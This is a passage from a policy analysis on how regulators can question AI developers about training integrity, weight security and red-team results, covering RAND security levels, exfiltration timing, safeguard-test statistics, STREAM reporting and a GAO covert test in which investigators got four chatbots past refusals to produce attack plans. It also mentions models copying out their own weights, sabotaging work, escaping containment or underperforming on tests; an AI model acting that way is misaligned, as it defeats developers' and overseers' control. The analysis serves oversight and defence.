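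*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), published six months before OpenAI's proposal, describes a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A more basic difficulty with using this format for training is that the model changes with every step and may acquire abilities that nobody anticipated when writing the case. OpenAI's plan to pause if the case fails partly addresses this, but someone first has to notice the failure.

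The dissent report also depends on employees feeling free to dissent. The New York Times report in DT Next says that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests, and the executives replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release date. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously. It also dismissed three safety researchers at about the time it published the guidelines. The researchers say the company punished them for speaking out or working with outsiders. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they warned of a chilling effect on former colleagues, while OpenAI says they had mishandled sensitive information. Whichever account is right, the dismissals may make employees less willing to express disagreement in a dissent report.

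Outside assessors are less exposed to that pressure. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four groups to complement its safety cases, under which the groups can receive checkpoints, source code and training data. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. An assessor would still need the checkpoints, code and data to look for tampering, if the assignment included it. One of the groups, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developer, which is a different question from whether a person altered the training.

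In December, OpenAI's leaders went further and proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. They left open how to enforce this and what role governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A regulator can request information before those questions are settled. OpenAI resumed frontier reinforcement learning on 1 October, three days after publishing its guidelines, and the Commission could ask for whatever safety documentation supported that decision.

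## Questions about who holds the model weights and how they are protected

The second question in Biden's executive order, as published in the Federal Register, covers "ownership and possession" of the model weights, but not who can read the file and send it elsewhere. That access matters more to a thief than ownership or possession. Because a thief can take any copy of a model, a useful answer to the question starts with where the copies are stored.

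Contracts and intellectual property law determine who owns a model and may sell or license it. Whoever's machines store the weights file has physical possession of it. Customers can use a model by sending it questions and getting answers, without receiving the file, but copying the model requires reading the whole file. OpenAI drew on this difference between using and copying in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. It named Microsoft as its technology partner and said that outsiders reached its most capable models through an API, a connection that returns the model's output, so that the weights remained under control.

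### An inventory for one model

Suppose a developer trains a model in one cloud company's data centre and serves customers from a second cloud company's. It lends a copy to a government tester, and a partner fine-tunes another copy on its own data. An inventory might look like this:

| Copy | Owner | Whose machines | Who can run it | Who can copy the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master copy | Developer | First cloud company | Developer's researchers | 12 of the developer's employees |
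| Copies that answer customers | Developer | Second cloud company, at three sites | Any customer, through the API | 5 of the developer's engineers, and cloud staff if they can reach the decrypted weights |
| Loan copy without safeguards | Developer | Government tester | 8 testers | The tester's 2 system administrators, until deletion on 30 June |
| Fine-tuned version | Developer owns the original, partner owns the changes | Second cloud company, in the partner's account | Partner's staff and customers | Partner's 3 administrators |

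The developer owns nearly everything in this table but possesses none of it, so telling a government "we hold the weights" would be wrong for every row. For each copy, officials would also want to know the version, when it was made, who holds the encryption keys and the deadline for deleting it.

The last row depends on how the partner fine-tunes the model. Some methods produce a small separate file of changes, which is useless without the original weights. Others produce a complete new set of weights, and a thief who steals them gets almost the whole model. If the partner fine-tunes through the developer's API, it never holds either kind of file.

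Backups and old checkpoints are the easiest copies of model weights to forget. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) lists extra, less secure copies among the ways weights can be stolen, and points out that one such copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. It also counts at least one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The two models were Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024. Meta had given outside researchers access before its model appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Sharing weights with outsiders is evidently a risk, and if a government asks for an inventory of copies, its own testers may be among the holders listed.

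The Code of Practice requires part of this list. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must keep a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. They don't have to record who owns each copy or who can read it, so the Commission would have to ask for that separately. BIS proposed quarterly reports, but a list of the copies that exist on one date would miss a loan that began and ended between reports. It would be better to ask for every copy made or deleted during the quarter.

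### After the weights are published

Under the Code, a signatory's security duties for a model end when it publishes the weights or securely deletes them, because the weights then no longer need protection from theft.

The question about ownership and possession can still be useful after a developer has published a model's weights. The developer may have kept other versions private, such as a larger model or a variant that was not trained to refuse dangerous requests. The answer can also show whether the weights were released deliberately or leaked, who approved any release, and who held the weights in the months before publication, when a theft would still have mattered. It can include the hash of the official file, so that users can tell a genuine copy from an altered one.

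The Code goes further and exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model the public can download. A thief would gain little by stealing a model weaker than one he can download for free. But models are seldom weaker in every respect. One that writes worse code than the best open model might still answer virology questions better, and the exemption does not specify how to compare them. A developer that relies on the exemption should say which open model and which tests it used for the comparison.

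### Layers of protection

RAND counted 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories that range from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. Strong protection against one category does little against another. A useful answer therefore covers several layers of protection and includes the attacks each has withstood.

The outermost layer of protection is the building and its hardware. Signatories of the Code let only necessary staff into data centres and inspect the sites for unauthorised people and devices. Small devices are worth looking for. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a machine. A developer that rents its computers depends on the cloud company's guards, so officials may have to ask the cloud company about physical security.

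The experts RAND consulted disagreed more about staff access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. RAND suggests giving researchers software that lets them run experiments without reading the weights file. Officials should therefore ask how many people can copy the weights and how many can only run the model through such software, because 300 people in the second group may pose less risk than 30 in the first. The Code requires signatories to authorise people and programs individually and to check those permissions at least every six months. Signatories also carry out background checks on employees and contractors who might reasonably gain access.

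Encryption makes the file unreadable without a key. The Code specifies at least 256-bit encryption, with the keys stored in a dedicated security chip, and allows decryption only into temporary memory. In the example above, the first cloud company might have the master copy but be unable to read it if only the developer held the key.

Encrypted weights are vulnerable when the model runs, because ordinary processors need them decrypted. Confidential computing addresses this by running the model in a sealed area of the processor that even the machine's administrator cannot look into. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although RAND judged it not ready for production in mid-2024. The Code requires it only "as appropriate", so a developer can sign the Code and still run some models without it. Officials would therefore learn more by asking who holds the keys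 and on which machines the weights are ever readable than by asking whether the weights are encrypted.

Limits on outbound data slow a thief who has got through the other layers, and monitoring gives staff a chance to notice him. Signatories install software that looks for intruders on all networks and devices, set alerts for copying to devices the company does not manage, and keep a team to respond. The time the team took to notice a simulated thief and cut him off is a much better measure of whether this works than the number of alerts.

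### RAND's five security levels

RAND grouped these measures into five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Weights only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
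| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that hinders copying, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Output limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation for stored weights, eight independent layers |

A developer at level 2 can have competent security throughout and still be vulnerable to its own employees, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. In 2024, RAND described level 5 as "currently not possible" and expected a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

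The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also says its lists are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. If a developer claims to be at level 4, a regulator can compare its measures with the list, but cannot conclude from a match that a foreign intelligence service would fail to steal the weights.

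RAND's 2024 report identified 38 routes for attacking model weights; VentureBeat had earlier given the number as approximately 40 when it reported the research. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identified 44 routes for attacking a different target, the techniques and know-how that make models better. Its new levels for protecting know-how build on the 2024 levels for weights and do not replace them.

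Know-how is harder to guard than model weights because it sits in documents, code and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It is also valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. An adversary with plenty of chips could use stolen methods to train a comparable model without stealing the weights. Biden's second question did not cover this kind of theft, so even a developer with a perfect answer could have its best methods stolen.

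### How long it takes to steal a terabyte

Weights are large files, which gives the defender an advantage that other secrets lack. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. The time needed to send it out depends on the speed of the connection:

- At 100 megabits a second: 8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^8 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.
- At 1 megabit a second: 8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

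At the higher speed, a thief could finish over a weekend, before staff returned, while the lower speed would give the security team three months to notice. If the thief hid the transfer in ordinary traffic and could use only 1 per cent of a 1-megabit connection without attracting attention, the theft would take about 25 years.

The thief can shorten these times by compressing the file. Many models still work fairly well at half a byte per parameter, which would cut 93 days to 46. He can also use several connections at once. A popular service needs many connections at this speed, because one megabit a second carries roughly 30,000 tokens of text, enough for about 600 users who each receive 50 tokens a second. If the developer opens 100 such connections and the thief can use them all, the uncompressed file again takes 22 hours. Officials therefore learn little from a limit on each connection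 unless they also know the total across all connections and whether one intruder could reach every one.

Legitimate transfers create another gap. At 1 megabit a second, the developer in the example would need three months to deliver its model to the second cloud company, so it will need a faster channel. A thief would probably target that channel, so officials should ask who can open it and how many people must approve each use.

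An outbound limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. It covers only the systems behind it, so the tester's and the partner's copies need their own limits. It also doesn't stop an intruder from using the model where it is, or a customer from collecting the model's answers and training another model to imitate them (distillation).

RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to reconcile with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The arithmetic supports the first group for systems that only have to send out text, but the second group has a stronger case in research, where staff constantly move large files between machines. RAND puts hardware-enforced limits at level 4. An intruder who controls the software cannot simply turn these off. The Code mentions output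 limits as one way to harden the programs that can reach the weights, but does not specify a speed.

### The attackers that Code signatories must plan for

Each signatory writes its own Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its security measures should withstand. The Code requires the goal to cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". In setting the goal, the signatory must take into account its models' current and expected capabilities.

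The named groups do not include foreign states. These are covered only if the signatory expects them to attack, and a company could say that it doesn't, though that would be hard to defend for one of the world's most capable models. The named groups correspond roughly to the attackers at RAND's level 3, but the Code's list of measures is shorter and does not require two independent layers of security.

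The Code treats models as possible insider threats that may copy out their own weights or sabotage the company's work. Signatories must run them in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside them. These rules give the Commission a firm basis for asking how developers stop humans or AI from stealing a model, the question Virkkunen described to Euractiv. The Code also requires signatories to check training data for signs of tampering.

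A signatory can replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same purpose, if it explains the substitution in its Model Report. It can also phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. The stated purpose of outside security reviews is to validate security "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a large developer could judge its own experts adequate and skip the review.

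The Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, must describe the Security Goal and all the measures, and explain how the measures meet the goal. It must also cover how far the measures align with relevant standards or guidance, and the Code gives RAND's report as an example. The measures can meet a goal that is too low, so the first thing to check is which attackers the company left out of the goal.

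### What the developers say about their own security

Developers publish targets, such as "We aim to stop criminal groups", much more readily than results. An example of a result would be "An outside team tried for six weeks, reached one server that held weights, and was detected after four hours." RAND's level 4 includes this kind of exercise, with both automated and manual attempts to steal the weights.

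Anthropic grades its precautions by AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which differ from RAND's similarly named levels. In its May 2025 report on meeting the ASL-3 standards, Anthropic called its first deployment under them part of an ongoing process and said its protections could be improved. The security standard was meant to protect against criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. Anthropic also said it had begun to restrict the bandwidth out of the systems that hold its weights. An official would need to know the bandwidth limit and the size of the weight file to judge that measure.

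In an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expected to need protection against theft by state-level adversaries once a model could automate an entry-level researcher's work or dramatically speed up AI development. By 2026 it seems to have become less confident. An unofficial summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Anthropic thought the higher security standards might be impossible to meet alone, and cites RAND's verdict that robust protection against states is not currently possible. RAND's verdict applied only to level 5. Level 4 is also aimed at state hackers, and RAND called it costly and disputed but not impossible.

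In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects to look for ways to make its information security much stronger. The launch met a roadmap goal, but the projects won't make the weights safer until they succeed. The same month, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. These reviewers can find flaws in the company's reasoning, but presumably wouldn't test its security by trying to break in.

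Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company will use separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond the policy. Regulators should request those documents rather than assume that the public policy is complete.

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the highest risk category for hacking. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI was stepping up its efforts to prevent theft, focusing particularly on the encryption that protects Astra's weights. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that category, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. The company said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and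 develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A model like that needs stronger protection, because a criminal group that stole it could attempt attacks that previously required a state's resources, and because such a model might itself break into the developer's network. Officials cannot tell from OpenAI's "particular emphasis" on encryption whether the weights would be safe from either threat. They would still have to ask who holds the keys and which attackers OpenAI has in mind.

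The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended RAND security levels for models with particular dangerous capabilities, with a higher level for models that could automate AI research than for models that could assist cyberattacks. These were recommendations for the whole industry, so a reader has to ask separately what level Google DeepMind had achieved itself.

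There is still little outside evidence about how well the weights are protected. METR and Redwood Research demonstrated vulnerabilities at OpenAI, but they did so in work on containing agents. An agent's escape route might also allow weights to be taken out if the agent could reach the file. None of the three companies appears to have published an outside team's account of trying to steal its weights.

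## Questions about red-team results

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, while someone with an ordinary account has to get past them. Officials therefore need to know both what the model can do at its most capable and how well its safeguards work. Biden's third question, about red-team results, covers both, but a developer can make its answer sound reassuring by presenting results on one as if they were results on the other.

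### Capability tests and safeguard tests

Testers measure a model's capability with its safeguards turned off, or they test a version that the developer has not trained to refuse. They try to bring out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation, by giving it tools, extra computing time, well-written instructions and sometimes extra training. If the model still fails a test of laboratory troubleshooting, it probably can't help anyone much with that task.

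In a safeguard test, testers use the same product customers get and try to make the model do something it should refuse, which the developer hopes they can't do.

Suppose a developer leaves a model's safeguards on and asks it 100 questions about a dangerous pathogen. The model refuses 98 and answers two correctly. Reporting this as a capability score of 2 per cent would make the model appear to know almost nothing about the subject, when the test shows only that it refuses direct questions. With the safeguards off, it might score 90 per cent. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that readers often cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model, poor elicitation or safeguards that nobody has tested hard enough.

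The rule BIS proposed in the Federal Register did not separate safeguard tests from capability tests. BIS wanted companies to report a model's "performance" in red-team tests and any measures they had taken to improve it. Better performance means that the model refuses more reliably in a safeguard test, but that it is more dangerous in a capability test. Although the rule's definition of a dual-use model disregarded safeguards, the rule did not specify whether companies should report tests with the safeguards on or off. BIS could have settled this in the questions it planned to send each company.

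### What officials need to know about a test

The same details matter for both kinds of test, but for different reasons.

| Detail | In a capability test | In a safeguard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Later training may have added abilities | A later update may have changed what the model refuses |
| Safeguards | Should be off, or the score may be too low | Should be on, as customers get them |
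| Testers' skill and time | Poor elicitation makes a model look weak | Beginners may give up where experts would succeed |
| Number of attempts | Shows whether a score is an average or the best of several tries | Shows how much a result of "no failures" is worth |
| Human comparison | How experts and novices score on the same questions | What the same people could find without the model |
| Changes afterwards | Whether the developer trained the model further and retested it | Whether a fix stops a whole method or only the exact wording the testers used |

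The number of attempts a model gets can change its capability score considerably. In a "pass@5" score, the model succeeds if at least one of five attempts is right. A model that solves a task in 20 per cent of single attempts will have a pass@5 score of about 67 per cent, if the attempts are independent. The higher figure is more relevant to someone writing attack software, who can quickly check whether each version works, while the lower one is more relevant to someone who would lose months on a failed laboratory experiment. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' reporting with the EU's Code of Practice, includes an example of pass@5 scores from tests related to weapons of mass destruction.

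It is easy to overlook how much time testers had. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. A team working under those conditions may find nothing because it had too little time to look.

### No failures in 300 attempts

Suppose a developer reports that its testers tried 300 times to get past a safeguard and never succeeded. How often might the safeguard still fail?

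Let *p* be the chance that any one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)^300. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A safeguard that fails 1 per cent of the time would still withstand all 300 attempts in about one of every 20 such tests. Statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound. The true failure rate could be far lower, but the test cannot rule out a rate that high.

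The bound depends on the number of attempts:

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Approximate upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A developer could truthfully report "no failures found" in all three cases, so the answer needs to include the count. The developer can disclose it without telling an attacker what the testers tried.

Even at a success rate of 1 per cent, someone who made 69 independent attempts would have a 50 per cent chance of at least one success, and 10,000 attempts across all users would produce about 100 successes.

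Real attackers do better than this calculation suggests because their attempts aren't independent. An attacker reads each refusal and changes the next request, so the fiftieth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Once one attacker finds a method that works, others can copy it. A test of 300 prompts written in advance doesn't measure either effect.

The testers' attempts may not be independent either. If they wrote ten versions of each of 30 ideas, and the versions of an idea tend to succeed or fail together, the 300 attempts amount to something closer to 30, and the upper bound would be nearer 10 per cent. The testers' ideas may also differ from those of the people the safeguard is meant to stop.

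Officials should ask how many distinct approaches the testers tried and whether they could adapt as they went. For adaptive tests, how long a skilled team took to succeed for the first time is usually more informative than the percentage of requests the model refused. If the team never succeeded, officials need to know how long it tried.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The Code's signatories already have to describe their tests and results to the AI Office in a Model Report. According to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition, they must also set criteria for how much risk they will accept and use those criteria to decide whether to continue developing, selling or using a model. Officials can therefore ask which result would have made the company stop, which they could not easily infer from a list of scores.

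The Code sets stricter requirements than BIS's proposed rule for how companies test their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Appendix 3.2, signatories must use elicitation that is at least state of the art and reduces the chance that a model deceives its testers. A model that recognises a test could deliberately perform badly, and a developer that relied on the score would then underestimate the model's capabilities. The elicitation must also match what potential misusers could do. If a developer is worried about criminals who can write software around a model and give it tools, its testers need to do the same.

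The Code also requires qualified outside evaluators, except for models already shown to be comparably safe and for signatories that cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says these evaluators' access can include the model versions with the fewest safety measures, which makes a proper capability test possible.

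In the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. METR (2025) has drafted a sample framework that companies can adapt to meet the Code. It covers the effectiveness of safeguards and the standards for model evaluations in separate sections, which would also be sensible in a developer's answers to the AI Office.

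The public gets less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish summarised versions of their Model Reports "as necessary", and if a summary omits the number of attempts, someone who has read only the summary cannot tell whether the full report omits it too. Small and medium-sized companies can also give the AI Office less detail, to the extent that their size and capacity require.

### The STREAM standard

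McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM so that published results would contain enough detail for outsiders to judge them. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks that measure chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat that each test relates to, and what a high or low score would show (3 criteria);
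- how the testers built and graded the test (9);
- the model version, the active safeguards and the elicitation (3);
- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs (3);
- comparisons with humans or another baseline (5);
- how the developer interpreted the results (5).

A report gets one point for each criterion it fully meets, half a point for each it partly meets, and none otherwise. Some criteria are alternatives to each other, because a test graded by software does not need a description of human graders.

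To get full credit for explaining what a score would show, a developer has to give the range of scores that would indicate a dangerous capability or its absence, and state whether it chose the range before running the test. A developer that chose the threshold after seeing the score could always pick one that the model had not reached. McCaslin and colleagues give an example in which science graduates without specialist training score 60 per cent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60 per cent almost certainly lacks expert skill, since the test is much easier than real laboratory work. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and the developer would need to test further.

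The last group includes how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about them. These details would show officials whether anyone had time to act on a bad result.

#### Hazardous detail

McCaslin and colleagues don't ask developers to publish anything that could help someone make a weapon. A developer can black out most of an example question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. A report also loses no points for leaving out sensitive details if the developer gives them to an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body.

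This arrangement seems workable for a public report, but its usefulness depends on what the statement says. Readers learn much less from "We received the test questions" than from "We checked the questions and agree that they cover the main steps that a novice would find difficult." Officials who can ask in confidence have less need for a substitute because they can request the missing details themselves. The next section covers which details a developer should withhold even from them.

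#### What a good score does not prove

STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, so a thorough description of a bad test could earn full marks. McCaslin and colleagues say nobody should use the score directly to judge whether a model is safe.

The first version of STREAM also excludes red-teaming and uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without a model's help. Many of its criteria would be useful for red-teaming too, but McCaslin and colleagues do not consider them sufficient. An official who used STREAM to frame Biden's third question would get good information about capability scores but would have to add questions about safeguards, such as how long the testers persisted and whether they could adapt.

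### How published reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose the three partly because these were among the most detailed reports at the time. The reports predate STREAM, so the developers could not have written them to match it.

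| Report | Best result for any one test (criteria at least partly satisfied) |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because not every criterion applies to every test. Reporting also varied within the o3 report, which at least partly satisfied only 8 of 22 criteria for another of its tests.

Reed and colleagues took the best score that any report achieved on each of 23 criteria and found that eight were fully met, eight partly met and seven not met at all. Developers could therefore improve considerably by copying one another. No report gave an example question, described its elicitation in full or stated what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong.

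Missing details can mislead readers. The Gemini report compared the model's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. One of the six comparisons unfairly favored the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

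The o3 report had the opposite problem. On a test of virology troubleshooting, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. The easier version probably no longer distinguished between the two models. OpenAI could not have followed a recommendation SecureBio had not yet published, but the case shows why officials should ask which version of a test a company used.

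The Claude report included results from 33 private questions about biological weapons but gave no example. Readers could not tell whether the questions tested factual recall or the ability to plan, which would be much more worrying. Anthropic had reason to keep the questions private, because publishing them could help an attacker or let the answers leak into a later model's training data. Publishing one heavily redacted question would have removed much of the uncertainty at little risk.

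All three scorers had also helped write STREAM, so they were not neutral about its value. As precautions, two of them scored most tests independently, all three discussed the differences, and they sent their ratings to the companies' safety teams for comment. Developers may have improved since spring 2025, but nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for reports from 2026.

A government can ask developers for information they haven't published, while other outsiders can collect only what is public. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), for example, proposes bringing published evaluation results together in one format, but it covers only what can be derived from the public record.

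### The GAO's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, tested safeguards itself instead of asking developers for their results. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help with planning attacks. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the GAO ran the tests without the developers' knowledge. Senator Maggie Hassan had requested the study, and the GAO released its report on 18 November 2026.

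MeriTalk (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. All four chatbots' safeguards responded, for instance by refusing requests or removing information, but the investigators still obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours of testing. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience to make plans, which the GAO judged largely viable after consulting experts and doing its own research.

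IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions mistakes in the answers: inaccurate maps, physical barriers that a chatbot had overlooked and an attack date that did not match a scheduled event. The GAO did not test every instruction. Kevin Walsh, who directs its technology and cybersecurity audits, told Cybernews in *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that the two bomb plans contained no such invented details. He may have meant only the instructions for the device, which a bomb squad commander had checked.

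#### What the GAO published and withheld

The GAO published the scenarios, the time limit within which it succeeded, the kinds of safeguards it encountered and its assessment of the plans. It withheld its prompts, the methods it used to bypass the safeguards and the identity of the chatbot behind each result, saying that such details could help others repeat the experiments. Walsh said there had been "rigorous internal debate" about publishing the research at all, but that staying silent would have meant ignoring the problem.

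Withholding the prompts was a bigger loss to readers than withholding the chatbots' names. Without the prompts, outsiders cannot see how much the investigators contributed or how many approaches they tried. The names would have added little, because the chatbots had faced different scenarios and could not have been ranked fairly.

Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these names cover several models, so a developer trying to reproduce a result would need the exact version and date.

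The 12-hour figure is useful but specific to these investigators. The GAO acknowledged that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. A beginner might take longer or give up, while an expert might need less time.

#### The companies' objections

Anthropic objected that the GAO had not compared the chatbots with ordinary internet searches and so had not measured how much the chatbots helped. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the study's scope. The objection weakens any claim that the chatbots made an attack much easier. It has less effect on the finding about safeguards, because the chatbots provided some of the information after initially refusing to.

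Anthropic also said that the tests captured a single point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support a comparison between chatbots. The GAO agreed with all three points. The four results cannot show that such investigators would always succeed, but they still make it unlikely that success is rare. If they are treated as four trials of the same kind, which is a simplification, four successes out of four are reasonably compatible with a true success rate as low as 47 per cent (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05).

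OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what investigators had added. The GAO referred to its methodology and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. This response answers whether the safeguards failed but not how much of each plan came from ChatGPT, which outsiders cannot determine without the transcripts.

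SpaceXAI, which owns Grok, said it treats accounts differently and that the paid US accounts the GAO used have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. If safeguards vary by account, officials should also request the account type.

All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI offered the most specific evidence. It reviewed 325 responses from the tests and found that three fell short of its policies. When it replayed the requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, the model refused the ones that had led to those three responses. IBTimes UK notes that the GAO did not independently verify OpenAI's check in its report.

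Three out of 325 is about 0.9 per cent, close to the failure rate that 300 clean attempts could not rule out. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT almost always behaved as intended, yet the investigators still got what they wanted. Walsh described a similar conversation about more than 300 prompts, in which one company's representatives pointed out that a third of the answers were benign, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. A persistent attacker needs only a few exceptions to these typical responses.

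OpenAI's replay is also limited because it shows only that the old requests no longer work on the new model, Astra. The investigators had adapted those requests to the old model, and they would have adapted to Astra's refusals if they had been testing it instead. A better check would be to let the same investigators try again with the same time limit and no fixed list of prompts.

The companies need details of successful red-team attempts so that they can fix the weaknesses behind them. In Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asks the GAO for any further detail it can share so that the company can reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI evidently had the requests, since it replayed them, but the published accounts do not show whether the GAO gave Anthropic as much detail.

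## What a detailed answer could reveal to an attacker

The GAO's prompts could help an attacker as much as an engineer trying to strengthen a chatbot's safeguards. Any useful answer to Biden's three questions raises the same problem, and how serious it is depends first on what the answer contains. Details that would not help anyone break in do little harm even if an attacker reads them.

### Four kinds of harm

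A detailed answer can reveal a weakness the developer has not fixed. It can also reveal which people, buildings and products protect the developer, which an attacker would otherwise have to learn through reconnaissance. It can disclose dangerous technical knowledge, such as a step in making a weapon, that someone could use without attacking the developer. It can also expose trade secrets, which mainly helps competitors.

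| Harm | Training integrity | Model weights | Red-team results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired weakness | Datasets that nobody checks | A route that worked in a simulated theft | A jailbreak that still works |
| Reconnaissance | Names of data suppliers and of staff who approve code | Sites, products, key holders, times of large transfers | What triggers an account ban |
| Dangerous knowledge | How to write poisoned text that passes a filter | Hardly any | Correct answers about weapons, working attack code |
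| Trade secrets | Data sources, training methods | Size of the model | Methods for getting a model's best performance |

A detailed answer about model weights would help an attacker most with reconnaissance. Red-team results are the main source of dangerous knowledge, and a full account of training would reveal the most trade secrets. Any of the three answers could reveal weaknesses that haven't been fixed.

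These harms last for different lengths of time. A weakness stops mattering once the developer repairs it, so the developer can then describe it fairly safely. A list of key holders stays useful until those people change jobs, and a trade secret until competitors find the same method or a better one. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous may stay useful indefinitely, so waiting does not make them safe to disclose.

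Harmless-looking figures can also reveal more when someone combines them. Suppose a developer reports that its weights take up 500 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and reports elsewhere that training used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If the model uses all its weights for every token, a competitor can apply the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token:

1.2 × 10^26 ÷ (6 × 5 × 10^11) = 4 × 10^13

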